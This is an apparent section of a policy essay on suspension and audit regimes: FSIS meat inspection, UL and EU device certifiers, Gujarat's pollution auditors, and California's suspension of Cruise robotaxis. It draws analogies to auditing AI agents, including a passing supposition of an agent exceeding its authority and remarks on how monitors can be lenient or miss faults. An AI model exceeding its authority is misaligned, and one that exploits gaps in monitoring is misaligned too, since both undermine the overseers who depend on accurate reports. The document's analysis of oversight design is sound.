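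The district manager can hold a suspension *in abeyance*, which leaves it formally in place but temporarily lets the plant resume production on agreed conditions. The plant must first carry out its corrections, and an FSIS officer then writes a plan for checking them. Inspectors report their findings to the district office every week, and the manager can reinstate the suspension if the plant breaks the conditions. The plant is therefore sampled more closely after it restarts, which would also suit an AI agent returning to work after a repair.

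A plant may appeal any of these decisions, first to the supervisor of the employee who made it and ultimately to the Administrator. Since 2022, it has had to appeal within 30 days of receiving the decision in writing. A plant whose suspension is not in abeyance may also request a hearing. To withdraw inspection, the Administrator must file a formal complaint. The grounds include shipping adulterated products, unsanitary conditions, or an owner unfit to run such a business.

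### Supreme Beef and the failed Salmonella samples

When FSIS made HACCP plans compulsory in 1996, it began testing finished meat for Salmonella to check whether the plans worked. For raw ground beef, the limit was 7.5 percent, the agency's estimate of how common Salmonella was in such beef nationwide. Each set had 53 samples, and no more than five could be positive. After three failed sets in a row, FSIS would suspend inspection.

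The binomial formula for sampling plans gives a plant at exactly 7.5 percent about a one in five chance of failing a single set, but less than a one in a hundred chance of failing three independent sets. Requiring three failures therefore made false stops rare, but it also allowed a bad plant to keep selling for months.

FSIS began sampling at Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, on November 2, 1998. In the first set, 25 of 53 samples (47 percent) were positive. The company described the measures it had taken and asked for time to evaluate its laboratory data before the second set. In that set, 11 of 53 samples (20.8 percent) were positive. Supreme appealed because its own tests of parallel samples had found only 7.5 percent positive, but FSIS rejected the appeal. FSIS agreed to postpone the third set by 60 days after the company committed to installing a hot-water source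 on its trimming lines, but withdrew the extension on learning that the company was only considering the installation.

The third set began in August 1999, and after five weeks FSIS told the company that it would fail again. On October 19, almost a year after the first sample, the agency gave notice that it intended to suspend inspection. Supreme promised to meet the limit within 180 days but did not explain how. On the day the inspectors were due to leave, the company sued, and a federal district court ordered them to stay.

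A plant at 7.5 percent would get 11 or more positives in 53 samples about twice in a thousand sets, so bad luck was an unlikely explanation for Supreme's results. The dispute was about what a high rate proved. Writing for a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Higginbotham (2001) held in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* that FSIS had no authority to impose the standard.

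Salmonella alone does not make raw beef adulterated, because ordinary cooking kills it, and inspectors routinely passed beef that contained it. FSIS therefore had to rely on a second definition of adulteration, which covers meat handled in unsanitary conditions that may have "rendered" it harmful. According to Higginbotham, "rendered" means that something in the plant must have changed the meat for the worse, so bacteria that arrived with the raw material did not qualify.

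Supreme said it had failed the tests because it bought beef trimmings, which carried more Salmonella than other cuts. The government didn't dispute this, but argued that a plant has to match its controls to the meat it buys, and that high Salmonella levels were a sign of weak controls. But FSIS tested only the meat leaving the plant, so it couldn't tell whether a bad result came from poor hygiene or contaminated purchases. The law gave the agency power only over hygiene.

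The government also pointed out that grinding meat inside the plant spreads Salmonella from infected to clean meat. The court answered that the tests could not measure this spread either. And since Salmonella in raw beef did not legally count as harmful, spreading it did not make the meat legally harmful.

The court distinguished a 1977 decision in which another appeals court had accepted that regulators could require processors to heat smoked fish to prevent botulism. That rule governed how processors treated the fish, not the fish they bought. The distinction makes sense as a reading of the statute, but customers receive the same bacteria whether the plant or its supplier introduced them. A grinder can also choose its suppliers, and a limit on bacteria in finished meat gives it a reason to choose carefully.

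To stop an operator based on samples, an auditor therefore has to measure what the law treats as grounds for stopping it. The auditor could measure inputs as well as outputs, so that the difference shows what the operator contributed. Alternatively, the law could make the bad output itself a breach, whatever its cause. A company that builds an agent on another developer's model could use Supreme's defence and argue that the failures came with the model.

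The ruling came too late to help Supreme, which had filed for bankruptcy in September 2000 and gone into liquidation the following May. It removed FSIS's authority to shut down a plant for exceeding the Salmonella limit, as CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported. The agency kept testing, and according to the trade magazine Food Engineering, two failed sets of tests would now lead to an immediate in-depth review of the plant's safety systems. Such a review can find unsanitary conditions, which a Salmonella count cannot prove.

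Current policy has the same gap. As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still lists failing the Salmonella standard as a ground for withholding or suspension after notice. The 2018 training text also listed it as a ground for withdrawal, but the Code no longer does. USDA spent years developing standards for raw poultry that would have barred companies from knowingly selling products contaminated with the most dangerous strains, making the contamination itself the breach. But the department withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to Truthdig's *After USDA Cuts, Complaints Over Food Safety Spike*, and FSIS lost about 9 percent of its staff in the first half of that year.

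### The Boar's Head plant in Jarratt

FSIS treats any detectable amount of *Listeria monocytogenes* in deli meat as adulteration, unlike Salmonella in raw beef, because people eat deli meat without cooking it. The bacterium kills an estimated 260 Americans a year. A single confirmed positive is a breach, and the company cannot defend itself by blaming a supplier.

In 2024 this trigger worked within a day, but people were already dying. On July 12, FSIS began investigating an outbreak of listeriosis, the disease caused by *Listeria monocytogenes*, which it traced to a plant in Jarratt, Virginia, where the delicatessen company Boar's Head made liverwurst, hams and hot dogs. On July 25, Maryland's health department confirmed the bacterium in an unopened package of liverwurst from a shop. FSIS suspended inspection of the liverwurst line the same day, as FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria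 monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) recounts.

The other lines kept running for four more days. On July 26, inspectors found condensation dripping onto hams and put numbered "U.S. Retained" tags on nine racks, about 10,418 pounds of meat. The next day they held nine more racks because a fan was blowing liquid from a leaking ceiling into the hallway where the hams stood. On July 29, genetic sequencing linked the liverwurst to the outbreak, and a swab from a pallet jack, a cart for moving loads, tested positive. FSIS then suspended all lines.

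FSIS's *Revision of the Notice of Suspension* (2024) explains why the wider scope was necessary. All the processing lines were in one room without walls between them, and workers moved pallet jacks and racks from line to line. The plant also had no written rules to keep workers from carrying bacteria between lines. FSIS had set the scope by production line, although the bacteria could spread through the whole room. The agency could have learned about the shared room and equipment before the swab came back positive.

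Even under the full suspension, FSIS agreed to let Boar's Head keep shipping raw material from Jarratt for processing elsewhere, as the company had asked, provided the shipments met the regulations. Marler (2026) reports this in *Publisher's Platform*, based on emails the agency released to him. Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, regards the records as damning. The exception is easier to defend because a later cooking step can kill bacteria in raw meat, but it depends on the next plant cooking the meat properly.

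The suspension could not cover meat that had already left the plant with the mark of inspection. FSIS can warn the public about such meat or ask the company to recall it. On July 26 Boar's Head recalled its liverwurst and about 207,528 pounds of other meat from the same line and day as the contaminated package. Four days later it extended the recall to everything the plant had produced since May 10, about eleven weeks of production and more than 7 million pounds. At that point, officials knew of 34 illnesses and two deaths. By the time the outbreak ended in November, they had counted 61 illnesses in 19 states, with 60 people hospitalized and ten dead.

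### Why nobody had stopped the plant earlier

Inspectors had recorded about 92 violations at Jarratt between January 2022 and August 1, 2023, according to Agri-Pulse. Blumenthal (2024), a US senator, cited USDA documents that listed 69 more over the following year. The records describe meat residue on equipment, dripping condensation, mould, insects and broken floors. FSIS's *Final Response for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2026) notes that each record reflects conditions at a particular time and that a company may still be appealing it. But about five violations a month over more than two and a half years would be hard to explain as isolated lapses.

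FSIS had the legal power to act on such a record. Recurring unsanitary conditions are a ground for suspension after notice, even without a positive Listeria test. But the regulation doesn't say how many violations count as recurring, so no number of them at Jarratt would have forced the agency to decide. At Supreme Beef, by contrast, FSIS had a precise trigger but no valid legal ground.

According to the agency's January 2025 review, inspectors recorded each violation and the plant had to restore sanitary conditions each time, but repeated violations can be a sign that the whole system has failed. Inspectors need training and tools to recognise such a pattern before they can take it to their superiors, and FSIS promised both. District offices also rely on a monthly list of plants with high violation rates to choose where to send a team for an in-depth assessment, and FSIS planned to revise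 the algorithm that produces the list.

An in-depth FSIS assessment at Jarratt in 2022 did not prevent the outbreak either. It concluded that the plant's problems could affect food safety if not addressed properly, but ended with "No follow up visit is necessary", according to Marler in *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?*. After the outbreak, FSIS began sending supervisors to plants where an assessment finds systemic problems.

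Virginia state employees had inspected the plant for the federal agency, FSIS. They received the same training as federal inspectors and had to follow the same rules, so the arrangement alone does not explain the failure. FSIS still tightened its agreements with the states and set clearer requirements for oversight. All inspectors at plants that make ready-to-eat food must now check weekly for specific Listeria risks, such as leaks, construction work or positive results from the company's own tests.

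Routine sampling had also missed the problem, even though FSIS tested Jarratt's products every month, the highest frequency in its programme. Twelve clean samples in a year rule out only contamination rates above about 22 percent, assuming that conditions stayed the same all year. Investigators took 81 samples during the outbreak, 20 of them from products, and only the swab from the pallet jack was positive. FSIS is considering routine swabs of equipment and surroundings, which may reveal poor sanitation before bacteria reach the food. For a similar reason, the invoice auditor reads the agent's steps as well as its results.

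An earlier suspension for dirt and condensation might not have prevented the deaths. The Independent's *Boar’s Head plant reopens after listeria outbreak that killed 10 people* reported that Natalie Dyenson, the company's chief food safety officer, attributes the outbreak to specific problems with liverwurst equipment and production. She argued that the dried residue had already gone through a step that kills germs. She has an obvious interest in this explanation, but FSIS lists poor sanitation as only one of the factors that may have contributed. Still, a suspension would have brought investigators into the plant, and they could have looked at the liverwurst line too.

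In the review, the agency judged its own conduct. In September 2024, Blumenthal had asked USDA's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, to investigate how the department had handled the violations. Henderson (2024) reported in October that an inquiry was under way, in *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation*. By January 2025 the Justice Department was also considering criminal charges, according to Fortune (2025). When Marler asked FSIS about the criminal investigation's status in June 2026, he received 78 pages of documents but no answer.

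Some of the promised reforms have gone ahead. In October 2026, FSIS was preparing to expand its testing at shops' deli counters, according to *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026). FSIS had assigned the long-term review of the Listeria rules to a scientific advisory committee, with recommendations due by 2026, but USDA dissolved the committee in 2025, as Truthdig reported.

FSIS lifted the Jarratt suspension in July 2025, about a year after imposing it, and the plant resumed production on February 2, 2026, according to Food Engineering's *Boar's Head Reopens Plant Connected to Listeria Outbreak* (2026). By then Boar's Head had replaced floors and drains, separated raw from ready-to-eat production and permanently stopped making liverwurst. It had also adopted a stricter form of Listeria control than the plant's previous reliance on sanitation alone. Food Safety Magazine reported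 that FSIS took over inspection from the state and announced 90 days of closer monitoring.

Inspectors recorded dozens of violations at another Boar's Head plant, in Petersburg, Virginia, between July and December 2025. The violations included dripping condensation, meat residue and failures to follow the company's own Listeria testing procedures. On October 25, an inspector found residue smeared on the moulds that shape the hams and noted that it was the fifth such violation in a month.

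## Private certifiers that can withdraw a safety mark

UL Solutions, an American company that tests and certifies products for safety, owns a trademark called the UL Mark and lets manufacturers put it on products that meet its requirements. UL has no official power over any factory, so its right to inspect a factory and interrupt sales comes from the contract the manufacturer signs to use the mark.

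Manufacturers accept these terms partly because OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires certification for electrical products and 36 other types of product used at work. Private laboratories that OSHA recognises, including UL, do the testing.

### What UL can do with its own label

UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2023) allow UL's inspectors to enter a factory or warehouse without notice during working hours, and to take samples there, in shops or anywhere else. Under UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance Requirements* (2023), the inspector at each visit picks products at random from those that carry the mark or are about to, and compares them with a written description of what UL certified. The inspector also checks the manufacturer's own tests and may send samples to a UL laboratory.

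If a product doesn't match its description or fails another requirement, the inspector issues a *variation notice*. UL (2014) gives the manufacturer three options: correct the affected products, remove the mark from them, or ask UL to accept the changed design temporarily. If the manufacturer asks, UL decides whether shipments may continue for a limited time or must stop. The third option is useful because a variation may be harmless. A manufacturer may have switched to an equally good component without telling UL, and scrapping those products would be a false stop.

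A manufacturer that disputes the finding can appeal and hold the products at the factory in the meantime. UL can also require it to stop selling them during the appeal. Before closing the notice, the inspector reviews how the manufacturer plans to prevent the problem from recurring, though UL doesn't require a formal written plan.

Removing the mark has a weaker effect here than it does with meat, because a manufacturer may still ship the unmarked products to customers who will accept them, although it may first have to change a model number that identifies them as certified. UL's strongest measure is to stop the manufacturer from using the mark at all. UL owns the labels, even though the manufacturer pays for them, and its inspectors may take all unused ones on demand. UL can also end the contract immediately if the manufacturer breaks it, or without cause on 30 days' notice.

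Besides carrying out its own inspections, UL requires manufacturers to tell it promptly when they learn that a certified product fails the requirements or could create a substantial hazard. Manufacturers must also keep a record of complaints and let UL see it.

OSHA requires little sampling. Recognised laboratories must visit a factory at least four times a year if it makes equipment for hazardous locations or if they suspect a problem there, but two visits a year are enough for other factories with a good record. They must also physically inspect a representative sample of each product at least once every two years, and one item may represent a whole family of similar products. By the formula for clean samples, finding no failure in a single item rules out only failure rates above 95 percent.

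Such a small sample is useful only if the factory makes every unit the same way, so that a wrong part in one probably means a wrong part in all. The scheme depends on the manufacturer's own testing to catch occasional defects. UL describes its inspections as a check on the manufacturer's controls, and the contract leaves the manufacturer responsible for the product. But the manufacturer normally has to keep test records for only six months. With two visits a year at irregular intervals, it could discard some records before an inspector saw them.

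Another certifier, FM Approvals, used to schedule its audits with customers "for courtesy and logistical reasons", according to its *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020). OSHA's 2019 directive required recognised laboratories to stop giving notice of audits, except in special cases such as seasonal production.

UL has much less control over products that have already left the factory. In April 2025, UL Solutions (2025) warned the public about switchboards made by New Light Controls. They carried genuine UL labels that UL had not authorised anyone to attach to a product. UL could only recommend that owners take the switchboards out of service. OSHA requires laboratories to have procedures or agreements with their customers for recalls and for removing marks. Laboratories must also tell OSHA immediately when a safety problem leads them to suspend or withdraw a certification, so the agency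 learns of the danger even if the manufacturer doesn't cooperate.

### The PIP breast implants

In the European Union, manufacturers generally need a certificate before they may sell any but the lowest-risk medical devices. Organisations called *notified bodies*, most of them private companies, issue the certificates. National authorities designate and supervise these bodies, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it.

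Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system and examined the design file for its implants. The file specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff used the warnings to hide the industrial silicone and the documents about it.

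A small random sample could have been enough to find the fraud. If half of the implants contained the wrong gel, a random sample of five would have included at least one of them 97 percent of the time. But TÜV Rheinland would have had to take the implants without warning, or buy them from distributors, and analyse the gel. It could also have found the fraud by checking the purchase records, because PIP bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

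The fraud came to light because implants were rupturing unusually often. The French agency for medical products inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved gel and halted sales that month. By then surgeons had put PIP implants into several hundred thousand women worldwide. In 2011 the French government advised women in France to have them removed as a precaution. PIP went out of business, and a French court convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

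Since PIP could not pay compensation, many women sought it from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too.

The Court of Justice held that the directive then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages.

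Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because the lower court had found no evidence that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. But in France, the Court of Cassation overturned a ruling in the certifier's favour in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the company had been negligent.

A duty that begins only when there is evidence of a problem gives a certifier little reason to look for one. An auditor who never inspects the implants is unlikely to find anything suspicious, and may then be less likely to be held liable than one who inspected them and reacted too slowly. Liability works better if the law also specifies what the auditor must sample.

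### What notified bodies must do now

In a 2013 recommendation, the European Commission noted that notified bodies interpreted the rules differently, and it set benchmarks for their assessments and unannounced audits. It recommended an unannounced audit at least once every three years. Team-NB (2015), an association of notified bodies, explained that such audits might also cover critical subcontractors and crucial suppliers. The auditors were to check the files and, if necessary to establish conformity, test a device.

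A recommendation is not binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, turned most of these ideas into legal duties. As adopted in 2017, its main provisions on audits and certificates were these:

| Provision | What the notified body must do |
|---|---|
| Annex VII, section 4.10 | Define the sampling criteria and test procedure before taking samples |
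| Annex IX, section 3.3 | Audit the manufacturer at least once a year |
| Annex IX, section 3.4 | Make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test a sample from production, or take devices from the market |
| Annex IX, section 3.5 | For the highest-risk devices, test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities bought or produced with the number of finished devices |
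| Annex IX, section 3.6 | As a general rule, replace the lead auditor after three consecutive years |
| Article 56(4) | Suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements and doesn't correct this by a set deadline |

The comparison of quantities is meant to catch the kind of fraud PIP committed. Surprise visits must happen at least once every five years, which is weaker than the three years the Commission had recommended. If a notified body did only the minimum, a manufacturer that changed its materials just after one surprise visit might have almost five years until the next. The annual audits could still catch the change, but the manufacturer may know their dates in advance.

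Article 56(4) requires notified bodies to act, whereas UL's contract mostly lets UL choose whether to. They must respond in proportion to the problem and explain their decision. A restriction might cover one type of device and leave the rest of the certificate in force. Without a valid certificate, the manufacturer can't lawfully put new devices of that kind on the EU market. Under Article 95, national authorities can order a recall of devices already sold.

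The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend these rules to make them simpler and less burdensome.

### When the audited company pays

UL and the notified bodies both depend on fees from the companies they inspect. A certifier known for strictness may lose customers to a more lenient one. UL's customer page, *Follow-Up Services*, promises a "mutually beneficial relationship" with the customer's UL representative. An auditor in such a relationship may find it hard to stop a customer's sales. UL earns something from finding faults, because it bills customers for extra inspections after a failure, but it would lose all future fees from a customer that left.

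One remedy is to have the government license the auditors, as California plans to do for AI. OSHA recognises only laboratories that are completely independent of the manufacturers whose products they test, though it allows those manufacturers to pay them. Recognition lasts five years unless the agency ends it sooner, according to OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC*, a notice about one laboratory's renewal. OSHA also makes it harder for manufacturers to escape a strict laboratory by moving a certified product to another. The new laboratory must obtain the old one's factory reports from the past 12 months and evidence that the manufacturer has resolved the problems in them.

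Rotation is meant to keep auditors from growing too close to a client. Under the Medical Device Regulation, only the lead auditor has to rotate. The notified body can keep the client and the fees for decades. A stricter rule would make the client change notified bodies, but the next one would still want to be hired.

There is some evidence from finance that payment affects judgement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgements than its business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

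### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a different way of hiring and paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported the plant's pollution to the state regulator. Audit teams already had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and could close a plant that broke the pollution rules.

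None of this had made the reports reliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For the plants in the new system, they made four changes:

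1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, much as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for evaluators of AI.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
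4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, auditors under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit. The engineers found that only 41 percent did. Many of the reported readings were suspiciously close to the limit, as a comparison of readings between 75 and 100 percent of it shows:

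| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hired its own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that the plant met the standard. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent, but the remaining gap between 39 and 14 percent shows that it did not end them.

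In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned and paid from the pool than at their other plants, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. The researchers attribute this to the regulator, which reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Accurate reports gave those plants a reason to clean up because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants at least once.

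Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the four changes worked as a package, but the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There is some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped on its own. About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit report in a given year, but correcting for this barely changed the results. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters harder that day. The experiment covered one state's pollution rules over two years, and its auditors took simple physical measurements. An auditor judging whether an AI agent exceeded its authority has more room to be lenient without reporting a false number.

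Duflo and colleagues expect the four changes to work best together. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, repeated readings would be a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors work. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of measuring would still have a reason to invent readings.

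## California's suspension of Cruise driverless taxis in 2023

On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits that let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, run driverless taxis. Three weeks earlier, a Cruise car had dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. The DMV depended largely on what Cruise told it, much as Gujarat's regulator had depended on auditors the plants hired. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency.

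### The permits and the first cut to the fleet

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars in stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply for a deployment permit to offer them to the public. The DMV gave Cruise a driverless testing permit in October 2020 and a deployment permit in September 2021. To charge for rides, Cruise also needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services.

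On August 10, 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco at any hour. The city had wanted the commission to impose safety requirements before any expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Driverless cars had been stalling in traffic and getting in firefighters' way.

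A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, which had its lights and sirens on, according to the trade magazine Government Fleet. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. Shrinking the fleet reduces the total number of accidents but not each car's risk of having one.

### What the DMV saw on October 3

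The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes the crash. At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, another vehicle struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk near 5th and Market Streets, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again.

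The software hadn't recognised that somebody was under the car when it pulled over after the collision. Cruise said the car moved to avoid causing another collision by standing in traffic, which is often a sensible precaution.

The next day, officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met with Cruise. The DMV wrote in its order that the video they saw ended at the first stop and that Cruise did not disclose any later movement. Electrek recounted that the public had heard a similar version, in which the car braked and then stayed where it was. After learning of the dragging, the DMV asked for the rest of the video. It received it on October 13 and suspended Cruise eleven days later. Cruise maintained that it had proactively shared information with the regulators.

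### Unsafe cars and a misleading account

One of the DMV's two legal grounds for suspending the deployment permit was that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation". The agency argued that the car's attempt to pull over had increased the risk of further injury. Because the evidence was a single crash, it said only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved.

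The DMV's other ground for suspension was that Cruise had "misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology. The DMV wrote that Cruise had made it harder to evaluate the cars in time by leaving out the dragging. A single misrepresentation is enough to trigger this rule, whereas the safety of a car is a matter of degree.

The California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit in a separate order. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.42*, the DMV normally had to give 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit, but it had to act immediately if people's safety on the road required it. For deployment permits, the California Code of Regulations let the DMV choose whether to suspend immediately.

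Both suspensions took effect immediately, and the police could impound any car that Cruise kept operating under the suspended deployment permit. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could still collect data and try out repairs on public roads. It had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days of the request. The driverless cars would stay off the road in the meantime.

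The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that "there is no set time for a suspension". To get its deployment permit back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension. The order didn't specify a test, a number of miles or an acceptable failure rate. This left the DMV free to ask for whatever evidence it found necessary as it investigated, but Cruise could not know in advance what would be enough.

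### The recall, the fines and the end of Cruise

Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in the rest of the country two days after the order. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after a collision of this kind. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

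Sampling ordinary trips would have been a poor way to find such a defect. By the 3/n rule, an auditor would need to observe 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out a rate above one per 10 million miles.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told regulators, and published the firm's report in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. According to the firm, staff had meant to show officials the whole video and let them draw their own conclusions, but a bad internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise then told them what they had missed, which left officials with a false picture of the crash. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators, and did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive. Its conclusion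 about intent deserves some caution because Cruise was paying for the investigation.

The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's behaviour for the same investigation. It found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so tried to pull over instead of staying still.

The fines came later and were small:

| Authority | Date | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
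| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

Cruise never resumed carrying passengers without a driver in California after the suspension. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding the service and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by then, and the fines amounted to about 0.02 percent of that. The suspension probably contributed to the decision, because it had stopped Cruise's revenue and let Waymo get ahead, but General Motors could have kept funding a comeback.

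The DMV also suspended the driverless testing permit of Pony.ai, another developer of driverless cars, after a car's driving software shut off and the car hit barriers in the road. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, the DMV let the company resume in 2022 only with a safety driver, later suspended it again and then reinstated it. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California. Even if a suspension can legally be reversed, the reversal may come too late for a young company that needs its investors to wait.

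### Too late, too harsh or justified

San Francisco officials had reason to think the DMV acted too late. They had warned about the expansion before the commission approved it, and the collision with the fire truck happened within days of the approval. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road for 22 days after the October crash, and the DMV had the full video for 11 of those days. If the cars were dangerous enough to suspend without notice, it is hard to see why the agency needed 11 days to do so.

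But the earlier incidents were mostly blocked roads and delays, and none of them revealed the defect that injured the woman. The DMV had also responded proportionately to the fire truck collision by halving the fleet. The stronger complaint is that the DMV took eleven days to suspend Cruise after seeing the footage. It could have asked for a temporary halt immediately and then taken its time over the legal grounds.

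By filing a recall, Cruise acknowledged that its software had a safety defect, so the halt was not a false stop. Critics who find the order too harsh can point out that a human driver hit the woman first and that Cruise estimated the dangerous manoeuvre was rare. Cruise also had a software fix about two weeks after the order. If the unsafe manoeuvre had been the only problem, the DMV could reasonably have let the cars return once it had checked the fix.

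Cruise's misleading account is the better justification for stopping every driverless car. The DMV had no independent data from the fleet, so it needed truthful reports to judge whether the defect was rare, whether the fix worked and whether there were other defects. Halting only some of the cars would not have made the company's reports about the others more reliable. An order issued for that reason should also have told Cruise how to regain the DMV's trust, for example by giving an outside engineer direct access to its recordings.

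### Powers short of a suspension

The DMV's new rules for driverless vehicles received final approval on April 28, 2026. They let the agency limit fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can now order a fleet cut like the 50% reduction it asked Cruise to make in 2023.

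The adopted text, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, also lets the agency shorten operating hours, close a type of road to the cars or require a safety driver in them. These restrictions are meant for problems that don't call for a full suspension. A restriction can take effect immediately if the DMV finds an "imminent hazard". The company then submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

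The rules for full suspensions also changed. The DMV may still suspend a deployment permit immediately for misrepresenting safety information. The old rules also allowed an immediate suspension if cars were "not safe", but the new ones require an imminent hazard. The DMV must give 30 days' notice before suspending a permit over an unreasonable risk of injury. It can also immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving software. If members of the public own any of the affected cars, the manufacturer must tell them about the suspension and the reason for it, which is the closest these rules come to requiring a mark.

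Several provisions address incomplete information. The DMV can demand video, the software version and a list of all similar incidents, and a company that doesn't respond may lose its permit. Every car must also keep a read-only recording of its sensor data covering at least the 30 seconds before a collision. In the Cruise case, the important events came after the collision, so the DMV would still have had to request that footage.

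Companies must now report every quarter their mileage and the cases in which a car became immobilised. The DMV can use these figures to calculate how often cars get stuck per mile and whether that rate is rising. It could use them to set a rate that triggers action, but the rules set no rate at which it must act.

Police provide another source of evidence. In autumn 2025, officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. Since July 1, 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considers the case urgent, and the DMV reviews the incident. The notices come from outside the company, but police watch some streets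 more than others, so the number of notices doesn't measure how often the cars break the law.

Emergency officials can also bar the cars from a small area. If they send an electronic order to clear a street, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The restriction ends with the emergency, and nobody has to prove the cars are unsafe.

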